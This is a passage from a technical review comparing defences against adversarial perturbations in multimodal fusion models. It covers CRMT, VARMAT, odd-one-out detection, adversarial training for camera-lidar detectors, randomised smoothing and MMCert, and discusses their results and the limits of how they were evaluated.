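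On UCF-101, CRMT raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points and attacked accuracy by 0.2 points. Zhang and Zhang describe the test set as having 3,783 clips, so 0.2 points is about eight clips. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

UCF-101 nevertheless provides the best evidence that CRMT has an effect that balancing alone does not. Gradient Blending had almost the same clean accuracy as CRMT, but its attacked accuracy was less than half of CRMT's and well below that of joint training. The other two balancing methods also made the model less robust, reducing attacked accuracy from 43.1% under joint training to 37.7% and 29.2%. Their encoders may have become more sensitive as they became more accurate, which would cancel the benefit of larger margins. CRMT avoided this loss of robustness,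 although it hardly improved on joint training.

Adding CRMT to adversarial training raised attacked accuracy by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 0.4 on UCF-101 and 0.5 on VGGSound. It raised clean accuracy by 10.6, 3.1 and 2.9 points respectively. On UCF-101 and VGGSound, the benefit is therefore mainly in clean accuracy, which is still worthwhile because attacked accuracy did not fall.

CRMT combines better with some methods than with others. Mixup, which trains on blends of different examples, had 19.2% accuracy under the joint attack on UCF-101, and 19.1% with CRMT added.

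### Which parts of CRMT matter

In Yang and colleagues' ablation on UCF-101, each training step improved robustness, but the orthogonal layer alone did not. The benefit was clearest for larger attacks, consistent with the tiny gain at a budget of 0.5.

This supports the idea that both the margins and the weights matter. But the same ablation would be more informative on Kinetics-Sounds, where the gains are large. It could show how much of the improvement under the sound attack comes from a better video encoder and how much from giving the sound less weight.

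### Other encoders and fusion methods

The improvement on Kinetics-Sounds doesn't depend on ResNet-18 in particular, but it does vary a lot with the design of the model. The arrows in this table run from ordinary training to CRMT:

| Model and dataset | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 for sound and video, Kinetics-Sounds | 64.2% → 74.4% | 28.6% → 47.5% |
| ResNet-18 for video, transformer for sound, Kinetics-Sounds | 55.4% → 58.1% | 21.0% → 27.1% |
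| Pretrained multimodal transformer, Kinetics-Sounds | 67.9% → 74.1% | 8.7% → 20.8% |
| MMTM, Kinetics-Sounds | 66.9% → 67.4% | 32.1% → 33.6% |
| Three modalities trained from scratch, UCF-101 | 44.9% → 56.4% | 39.6% → 43.1% |
| Image and text, Food-101 (attack on image only) | 82.2% → 82.6% | 72.8% → 73.1% |

MMTM is a module that lets the encoders exchange information partway through. CRMT barely improved MMTM, and the video stayed weak. With the sound removed, CRMT raised accuracy from 20.3% to 31.7%, compared with the 59.1% it reached in the additive model. When the encoders mix their features, a strong sound signal can reach the video features, which may then have a large margin even though the video encoder hasn't learned much.

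A multimodal transformer trained from scratch on VGGSound also gained little from CRMT. Its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under PGD on the sound and from 32.6% to 34.0% under PGD on both inputs, but fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under PGD on the video. Even without a defence, the transformer's 32.6% under PGD on both inputs was well above the ResNet-18 model's accuracy, which was 5.6% without CRMT and 12.4% with it. Differences in preprocessing could explain some of this gap, since they change what an attack with a given budget can do, but the choice of encoder may matter more than the margin loss.

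Pretraining can also matter more than the choice of method. In the test with three modalities on UCF-101, starting CRMT from pretrained encoders raised clean accuracy from 56.4% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 26.2%, so features that work better on clean data can evidently be much easier to attack.

Food-101 is the clearest case of CRMT failing to train a neglected modality. The jointly trained model scored 78.3% without the image and 5.0% without the text, so it relied almost entirely on the text. CRMT raised the score without the text to only 7.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the large difference in performance between text and images. But Gong and colleagues reached 64.6% on Food-101 with an image-only model, so the images contain plenty of useful information. A stronger margin loss or a different training schedule might have helped. Yang and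 colleagues also attacked only the image, and an attack on the text matters most because the text is the input the model relied on most.

### How demanding the attacks were

The budgets were very small for video. The Kinetics-Sounds models saw three frames from each clip. If each frame had 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an l2 budget of 1.0 would let the values change by an average of about 0.4 of one brightness level. An l∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice in the tests described earlier, allows a change with an l2 norm of up to 21 on the same frames. The high scores under the video attack don't show how well the models would withstand attacks of that size.

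The same l2 budget probably allowed a relatively larger change to the smaller spectrogram, which may exaggerate the gap between the sound and video columns. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between training methods within a column, provided that the models received inputs on the same scale.

FGM and PGD are also a narrow set of attacks. The CRMT paper doesn't test a gradient-free attack, an attack on the fused margin or an attack designed around CRMT, and it doesn't give the number of PGD steps. The lack of an attack on the fused margin is a particular concern, given the risk of vanishing gradients.

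PGD was at least as strong as FGM against every CRMT model in the main tables, so these models don't show the most obvious symptom of misleading gradients. Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that shifts the joint features instead of raising the classification loss. Under this attack, accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds was 34.0% for joint training, 55.6% for CRMT, 58.8% for adversarial training and 68.9% for CRMT combined with adversarial training. Because the attack doesn't depend on the softmax, a vanishing cross-entropy gradient can't explain the improvement. Feature vectors with larger norms might, since the attacker would have to move them further to change the prediction.

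Other results suggest that CRMT's scores would fall further under stronger attacks. Replacing FGM with PGD in the attack on the sound lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for CRMT and 2.1 points for adversarial training. On VGGSound, the same replacement in the joint attack halved CRMT's score, from 24.8% to 12.4%, but lowered adversarial training's only from 41.3% to 40.9%. More steps, random starts or another loss might reduce CRMT's scores even more.

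Scores under large FGM attacks are especially hard to trust. After four rounds of CRMT on UCF-101, accuracy was 41.1% at a budget of 0.7 and 36.3% at 3.0. A large enough attack on both inputs should bring accuracy close to zero, so FGM's single long step probably overshoots the perturbations that work. If the ablation also used FGM, its gains at large budgets are hard to trust for the same reason.

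### Later tests

There appears to be no independent replication of CRMT without adversarial training. Several later papers build on its theory or cite it, but none repeats this test. Gong and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used random noise. Zhang and Zhang used noise and missing inputs, and CRMT was not among their ten baselines. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran adversarial attacks, but they compared their method with fast versions of adversarial training.

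Zhang, Liang and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test, a comparison of defences that included CRMT with adversarial training. They applied each defence to eight audio-visual models and attacked both inputs with full access to the model. Their attack raises the classification loss, keeps the perturbed features steady over time, and makes the sound and video features less alike. It is more varied than PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but it isn't designed around CRMT.

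On Kinetics-Sounds, the three defences that used adversarial training beat the others by 10.9 points. CRMT with adversarial training came second, ahead of ordinary adversarial training and 2.3 points behind the defence that Zhang, Liang and colleagues designed. It was also second on MIT-MUSIC, 2.2 points behind. The winning defence had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the same kind of attack used in the test.

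This supports adding CRMT to adversarial training, at least on data like Kinetics-Sounds. It doesn't show how well CRMT would work by itself, or how well either version would withstand an attack on the sound alone under the same conditions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also don't report clean accuracy for the defended models, so the evidence for the rise in clean accuracy still comes from Yang and colleagues' own experiments.

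## Other defences and how to choose between them

CRMT strengthens the clean inputs but doesn't train a model to rely less on an attacked one. Other defences make the model less sensitive to each input, look for the attacked input and leave it out, or train directly on attacks. Randomised smoothing aims to guarantee robustness.

### Penalising sensitivity to each input

The guaranteed radius is the fused margin divided by the vulnerability indicator. CRMT's first step enlarges the margin, but a model also becomes safer if its output changes more slowly with each input. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues take this approach in VARMAT, which adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each example, training minimises:

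L(f(x + δ), y) + β · Σ_m ‖∇_m L(f(x), y)‖

The first term is the loss on a perturbed example, as in ordinary adversarial training. In the second, ∇_m is the gradient with respect to the encoded features of modality m, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The modalities to which the loss is most sensitive contribute most of the sum.

This penalty differs slightly from the denominator of the bound. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the fused margin multiplied by 1 minus the probability of the correct class. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the margin less sensitive or by making the model more confident. Confidence gained only from larger logits doesn't improve the guaranteed radius, and it can hide the gradients that an attack on the cross-entropy loss uses.

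To save time, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used fast adversarial training, which creates each perturbation in a single gradient step. They compared four versions of it with and without the penalty. The table shows some of the results under a 10-step PGD attack on the features of all modalities at once. Each arrow goes from the result for plain fast adversarial training to the result for VARMAT.

| Dataset and version | Clean | Under PGD |
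|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, FGSM-RS | 78.8% → 79.2% | 55.8% → 68.5% |
| CMU-MOSEI, FGSM-PCO | 79.3% → 78.7% | 61.7% → 65.6% |
| UR-FUNNY, FGSM-PCO | 62.5% → 63.9% | 41.2% → 59.6% |
| AVMNIST, FGSM-EP | 67.7% → 62.2% | 0.4% → 11.1% |

(UR-FUNNY tests humour detection from video, text and sound. AVMNIST pairs images of digits with sound.)

The 12.7-point gain in the first row is the largest on CMU-MOSEI under this attack. The other three versions started from stronger baselines and gained between 3.7 and 4.8 points. On AVMNIST, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points, and the attack still succeeded on almost nine examples in ten.

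The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. All the models were trained on attacks of strength 0.01 but tested here on attacks of strength 0.5. Plain adversarial training on stronger attacks might have closed some of the gap.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran PGD on one modality at a time on CMU-MOSEI. They report that VARMAT greatly improved robustness for the most vulnerable modalities and maintained it for the others. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality in each epoch worked less well than penalising every modality, and lowered the FGSM-RS result from 68.5% to 62.6%.

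### Why penalising feature size gave false robustness

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried penalising their full vulnerability measure, the length of the loss gradient times the length of the features. The FGSM-RS version's accuracy was 75.8% under the same feature attack, close to its accuracy on clean data, but 7.2% when they attacked the raw inputs.

The feature attack had a budget proportional to the length of the features, so a model with shorter features faced smaller perturbations. This can mislead. Suppose one feature is always 10 and has no effect on the prediction, while a second is 1 for guitar and −1 for violin. The feature vector then has a length of about 10. An attacker who may change it by half its length can move the second feature from 1 to −4, which makes the model predict violin.

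If training removes the useless constant, the length falls to 1, so the attacker can lower the second feature no further than 0.5 and the prediction stays correct. The model now passes the test, but it responds to every raw input exactly as it did before.

VARMAT avoids this problem by penalising only the gradient. However, lengthening the features and shrinking the next layer's weights to match lowers the gradient without changing any prediction. Attacking the raw inputs is a good check for both problems, since training can't rescale the inputs.

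In this check, three versions of VARMAT scored between 39.3% and 53.7%, but the FGSM-RS version, which had the largest gain in the feature test, scored only 9.6%. The comparison didn't include adversarial training without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether VARMAT helps against attacks on raw inputs. Some of the perturbations also produced values that real inputs can't take.

### Keeping the encoder sensitive

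Making every layer less sensitive can make an attack harder to detect. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* shows why with a short calculation. Suppose a detector needs the features of clean and faulty inputs to be at least 0.5 apart. An encoder with Lipschitz constant L can move its features by at most L times the size of the fault, so L must be at least 5 to reveal a fault of size 0.1.

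The method resolves this conflict by training the encoders on clean data, freezing them while they are still sensitive, and then training a less sensitive block to correct faulty features. A detector flags inputs that need correction. On data from a simulated robot with a camera and motion sensors, the method's error in reconstructing the clean inputs was 37% lower than that of the best of six earlier methods.

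The faults in these experiments were simulated sensor failures, not perturbations chosen by an attacker. An attacker could search for a change that passes the detector, or one that the correction block makes worse. Separating detection from correction is still useful for fusion models.

### Finding and excluding the attacked input

Yang, Lin and colleagues train a fusion model to notice which of its inputs doesn't fit with the others. They add an odd-one-out network, which takes the features from all k inputs and outputs k + 1 probabilities. For each input there is a probability that someone has perturbed it, and the last probability is that all the inputs are clean. The training loss is:

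−log o(z)_{k+1} − Σ_i log o(z_i*, z_−i)_i

Here o is the odd-one-out network, z is the list of clean features, and z_i* denotes the features of input i after an attack. The first term trains the network to recognise clean examples, and the sum trains it to identify which input was attacked.

The probabilities then control the fusion:

z_output = Σ_i o(z)_i · e_i(z)

Each e_i is a small network that combines every input except input i, and e_{k+1} combines them all. If the odd-one-out network gives the sound a probability of 0.9, 90% of the weight goes to a combination that doesn't contain the sound. The other 10% goes to combinations that do, so the model reduces the attacked input's influence without removing it.

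Yang, Lin and colleagues freeze the encoders and train only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers, on attacks against the whole defended model. This means training 6.8 million of about 208 million parameters on KITTI, but 57.9 million of about 89 million on EPIC-Kitchens. Each training step needs a separate attack on every input, with gradients that pass through the frozen encoders, so freezing them saves less computation than you would expect from the parameter counts.

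The next table compares ordinary concatenation with the defended model, using the same tasks and attack budgets as the tests of undefended models.

| Task | Clean | Attack on one input |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, verb and noun both right | 30.2% → 31.4% | frames 0.0% → 16.8%, optical flow 0.0% → 22.1%, sound 0.0% → 22.1% |
| KITTI, average precision for cars | 93.5 → 90.6 | camera 14.3 → 85.1, lidar depth 1.6 → 87.8, stereo depth 3.6 → 89.8 |
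| MOSI, positive or negative | 79.8% → 82.0% | sound 56.9% → 73.2%, video 51.2% → 69.9%, text 39.5% → 66.1% |

The results are most impressive on KITTI, where clean performance fell by 2.9 points but the scores under attack were only 3 to 5.4 points below those of detectors trained without the attacked input. Gated fusion, which learns a weight for each input, scored between 41.6 and 57.2 for cars after training on the same kind of attack.

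Detection is essential to the gains on both EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI. When Yang, Lin and colleagues replaced the output of the odd-one-out network with random values, accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens returned to 0.0% under every attack, and the car scores on KITTI fell to between 1.1 and 17.9.

On MOSI, the model with random detection still scored 74.5% under the sound attack, 61.7% under the video attack and 63.0% under the text attack, so most of the improvement there seems to come from training the fusion layers on attacked examples. Detection did help on clean data, where the full method scored 82.0% and the version with random detection scored 75.4%.

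As noted earlier, the attacks used only 10 steps, so the scores of the defended models may be too high.

### Overlap and the need for a third input

The odd-one-out network can only check information that the inputs share. On KITTI, the camera image and both depth maps show the position and shape of the same car, so a false car in one of them contradicts the other two. In a kitchen video, the sound of running water fits washing a plate or a carrot equally well, so if an attacker makes the frames look like a plate instead of a carrot, the sound doesn't contradict them.

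Detection rates follow this pattern:

| Task | Clean examples recognised as clean | Attacked input identified |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 96.2% | 93.5–98.2% |
| MOSI | 94.8% | 86.4–95.3% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8% | 73.4–88.6% |

Random guessing would score 25%. On EPIC-Kitchens, the network wrongly reported an attack on a third of the clean clips, but clean accuracy didn't fall. A false alarm may do little harm if the remaining inputs are enough to classify the clip.

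Yang, Lin and colleagues also tried comparing the predictions of separate single-input models instead of their features. This was usually less effective, and on EPIC-Kitchens it identified attacks on the optical flow only 41.3% of the time. A prediction contains much less context than a list of features. Even on a clean kitchen clip, two models may predict different verbs because one of the inputs is ambiguous.

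When a model has only two inputs, a conflict between them isn't enough to identify which one was attacked. Suppose the video shows a guitar and the sound matches a real violin. The clip could be a guitar performance with an attacked soundtrack or a violin performance with attacked video. If the attacker has imitated real features closely enough, the detector receives the same features in both cases, and no amount of training can enable it to tell them apart.

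A detector might still find traces of a clumsy attack, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to remove them. A system whose two inputs conflict can also report the conflict and decline to answer. If its designers know that attackers can reach only the microphone, the system can rely on the camera. Otherwise it needs a third source of evidence to decide between the two inputs.

The third source also has to be independent of the other two. If someone tampers with the camera in EPIC-Kitchens, the false frames and false optical flow could agree, making the clean sound appear to be the corrupted input.

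### Adversarial training on one input or all of them

Adversarial training works with any number of inputs and needs no overlap between them. The main choice is which inputs to attack during training. A model that withstands every attack on all inputs at once also withstands single-modality attacks with the same budgets, because a joint attacker can leave the other inputs unchanged. But training a model to withstand every joint attack is harder and may not succeed.

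*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared these choices for detectors that use a camera and lidar. It tested early and late fusion on the Waymo and KITTI driving datasets. The training attacks changed camera pixels by up to 2 brightness levels or moved lidar points by up to 0.3 metres.

Training on attacks on one sensor often gave poor results. For the early-fusion detector on Waymo, training on whole-image attacks lowered clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less robust to image attacks, except at attack strengths where every detector did badly. Late fusion did gain some robustness to whole-image attacks. Training on lidar attacks made the early-fusion detector more robust to attacks on the full lidar input and lowered clean mAP less, to 0.301.

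Training a detector against attacks on one sensor also tended to make it perform worse under attacks on the other. Detectors trained on image attacks did much worse under lidar attacks than detectors with ordinary training. Training on lidar attacks usually reduced performance under image attacks too, but by less. Part of the drop arose because the detectors already performed worse on clean data.

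A change in the weight given to each sensor could also contribute. In the earlier guitar example, suppose training on sound attacks halves the sound's integration factor to 1 and doubles the video's to 2, while the encoders stay the same. The fused margin is then 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.7. The guaranteed radius for the sound rises from 0.6 to 2.7 / 3 = 0.9, while the video's falls from 7.2 to 2.7 / 1 = 2.7. Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't measure integration factors, so this is only a possible explanation.

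VARMAT's experiments give some further evidence against training on attacks on one input. With FGSM-RS, accuracy under the later attack on all modalities was 51.9% when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had attacked only the video during training, and 55.8% when they had attacked every modality. Training on video attacks alone was worse for three of the four versions.

Li, Zheng and colleagues list training against attacks on several sensors as a countermeasure to the cross-sensor effect. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests, this worked better than training against attacks on one sensor, but the gains over ordinary training were small and inconsistent. Early fusion became somewhat more robust to attacks on the whole image or the full lidar input, while late fusion was still less robust to image attacks than with ordinary training. All the jointly trained fusion detectors also did worse than those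 with ordinary training when lidar attacks were confined to the boxes around cars.

The area that the training attacks covered also mattered. The next table gives clean mAP for early fusion on KITTI, where the ordinarily trained detector scored 0.478.

| Sensor attacked in training | Attack on the whole input | Attack only inside car boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.411 | 0.441 |
| Lidar | 0.398 | 0.412 |
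| Both | 0.424 | 0.446 |

Training on attacks confined to the car boxes always reduced clean performance less than training on attacks on the whole input. In joint training, it also almost always improved robustness more, even against attacks on the whole input. One reason may be that training on whole-image attacks made the detectors too cautious. Wang, Wu and colleagues show a detector that draws a far larger box around a car after this training, so the box no longer shows where the car ends.

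These results are limited because the Waymo test set had only 202 frames and the training used a fast one-step attack. Training with iterated attacks might have produced stronger detectors, but it would have taken much more computation. With 10-step PGD, each training step needs roughly ten extra forward and backward passes, and attacking three inputs separately triples that number.

Adversarial training also worked much better for the audio-visual classifiers in the CRMT experiments than for car detectors, so the poor results there may not apply to classifiers. The encoder can matter more than the choice of attack, as with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

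Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that undefended fusion detectors were more robust to single-sensor attacks than detectors using only the attacked sensor. Yang, Lin and colleagues found little such advantage on KITTI, but their attack budget for the camera was about eight times as large, and they changed the depth maps directly instead of moving lidar points. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests, early fusion was more robust than late fusion to whole-image attacks, but this advantage largely disappeared after adversarial training. Late fusion was more robust in the small gold-price network, so neither design is reliably safer.

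### Guarantees from random noise

A defence that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by adding random noise to many copies of an input and predicting the class that wins most often. For Gaussian noise, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* gives the standard formula. When the winning class needs a probability above one half, the certified radius is:

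r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Randomised smoothing extends easily to single-modality attacks on continuous inputs. A system can add noise of size σ_a to the sound and σ_v to the video and estimate one value of p. An attack on the sound doesn't change the distribution of the noisy video, so the radius is σ_a · Φ⁻¹(p) for the sound and, by the same reasoning, σ_v · Φ⁻¹(p) for the video. Neither calculation needs an additive model, so smoothing also works for transformers that mix their inputs. But more noise hides more of the evidence, which lowers p and usually lowers clean accuracy too.

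These two radii don't protect against an attacker who perturbs both inputs at once. The bound for the additive model has the same limitation. In the guitar example, a sound perturbation of 0.5 can lower the margin by 3.0, and a video perturbation of 6 can lower it by another 3.0. Each perturbation is inside its own radius, but together they can lower the margin by 6.0, which is more than the original margin of 3.6.

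The hybrid method calculates a joint guarantee for an image and a text against an attacker who changes the image slightly and adds tokens to the text. Its main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. Among the examples that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token. Smoothing only the image gave 3.99, so covering the extra token reduced the average radius only slightly.

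The guarantee covers only an "unsafe" verdict. The system flags a pair as unsafe if it estimates that more than 0.0046% of noisy copies are unsafe, so with 10,000 copies, one unsafe result is enough. This low threshold makes it easier to certify that an attacker can't hide unsafe content, but it could also cause many false alarms on safe content, which the certificate doesn't limit.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with about 156 seconds for smoothing only the image. A faster version took about 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees. Running the model thousands of times takes up almost all of the time.

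### Guarantees against a few changed elements

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses random sampling instead of Gaussian noise. It divides each modality into basic elements, such as pixels or video frames, and the model classifies many small random samples of these elements. The most common answer becomes the prediction. The certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of elements in each modality by any amount. Setting the limit to zero for all modalities except one gives a certificate against single-modality attacks.

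The guarantee depends on the chance that a random sample misses every changed element. If modality i has n_i elements, the attacker changes r_i of them and each sample keeps k_i, that chance is:

q = Π_i C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. A sample that misses every change, which happens with probability q, gets the same answer as before. In the worst case, all the remaining samples switch from the winning class to the runner-up. Apart from a small rounding correction, the prediction is therefore safe if the winner's lead in probability is at least 2(1 − q).

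Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of people speaking with different emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 sound elements, and each sample kept 5 frames and 1,000 sound elements. If an attacker changes 8 of each, a sample has a 0.675 chance of missing all the changed frames and a 0.904 chance of missing all the changed sound elements. The product is q = 0.61, so the winning class needs a lead of 0.78. MMCert guaranteed a correct prediction for more than 40% of clips at this size of attack, while an earlier method that sampled from one combined list of elements guaranteed none.

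Certified accuracy fell to zero at 10 changed elements of each kind because Wang, Fu and colleagues drew only 100 samples per clip. Certification at this size needs a lead of 0.93, but even if all 100 samples agree, the confidence level used supports a probability of only about 0.915 for the winning class. More samples would allow some larger certificates but require proportionally more computation.

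However, the guarantee covers very little sound. Each 3.6-second clip has 79,380 sound elements, which are measurements taken 22,050 times per second. With these settings, the formula can't certify more than 54 changed elements in the sound alone, or about 2.5 milliseconds, even with unlimited samples. A faint perturbation of the whole soundtrack changes nearly all the elements, far more than the guarantee covers.

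The same problem arises on KITTI Road, where the model marks the drivable area using a colour image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. Each sample kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. For an attack on one image, the formula can cover at most 35 colour pixels or 322 depth pixels, so a 6-by-6 patch in the colour image exceeds the limit. Keeping fewer pixels would raise the limit but give the model less information. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fewer elements from the input that an attacker can change more, as long as clean accuracy doesn't suffer.

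Sampling also works badly when the answer depends on how the inputs combine. In the LLaVA-Guard tests, each image and text was safe alone, but the pair was unsafe. A method like MMCert couldn't certify any of these examples, because the model rarely detected the unsafe combination from small samples.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies sensor-fusion systems against semantic transformations, which alter a scene in a structured way instead of adding arbitrary noise. It found that current fusion models are more robust to these transformations than single-sensor models. This is consistent with the failures under pixel attacks, because a transformation gives an attacker far less freedom than changing each pixel separately.

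### Choosing a defence

A good first step is to remove each input in turn and compare the model's performance with that of a model trained without that input. If the remaining inputs contain enough evidence but the full model makes little use of them, margin-based regularisation is a sensible first defence to try. It doesn't require attacks during training and often improves accuracy on clean data. The full method suits models that add together separate scores from each input, and it can't create evidence that an input doesn't contain.

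If attacks are a serious concern, it makes sense to add adversarial training, which worked better with CRMT than alone in the CRMT experiments. Training should include attacks on every exposed input, and clean accuracy and robustness to attacks on each input should be measured separately. If a full iterated attack takes too much compute, a gradient penalty is worth trying, provided that the final test uses attacks on the raw inputs.

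When a model has three or more independent inputs that describe the same thing, the odd-one-out method is the strongest candidate. Adding margin-based regularisation could also help, because the model has to rely on the remaining inputs after it excludes one, but the combination would need its own test. When a guarantee is essential, the choice depends on whether the attacker is likely to change every element of the input slightly or a few elements completely.

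| Defence | Number of inputs | Overlap needed | Computing cost | Guarantee | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based regularisation (CRMT) | Two or more | Each input should help identify the answer | Low, with no attacks in training | None as published | Usually rises |
| Gradient penalty with fast adversarial training (VARMAT) | Two or more | None | Moderate, with one-step attacks | None | Often changes little, but fell 5.6 points in one test |
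| Odd-one-out network | Three or more, from independent sources | High | High, with attacks on each input but few trained parameters in some models | None | From a 2.9-point fall to a 2.2-point rise |
| Adversarial training on all inputs | Any number | None | High with iterated attacks | None | Little change for some classifiers, clear losses for car detectors |
| Gaussian smoothing | Any number of continuous inputs | None, but noisy copies must remain recognisable | High, with thousands of predictions per example | Yes, for small l2 changes | Usually falls as noise increases |
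| Random sampling (MMCert) | Any number | None, but small samples must be enough to classify | High, with 100 or more predictions per example | Yes, for a few changed elements | Depends on how much each sample keeps |
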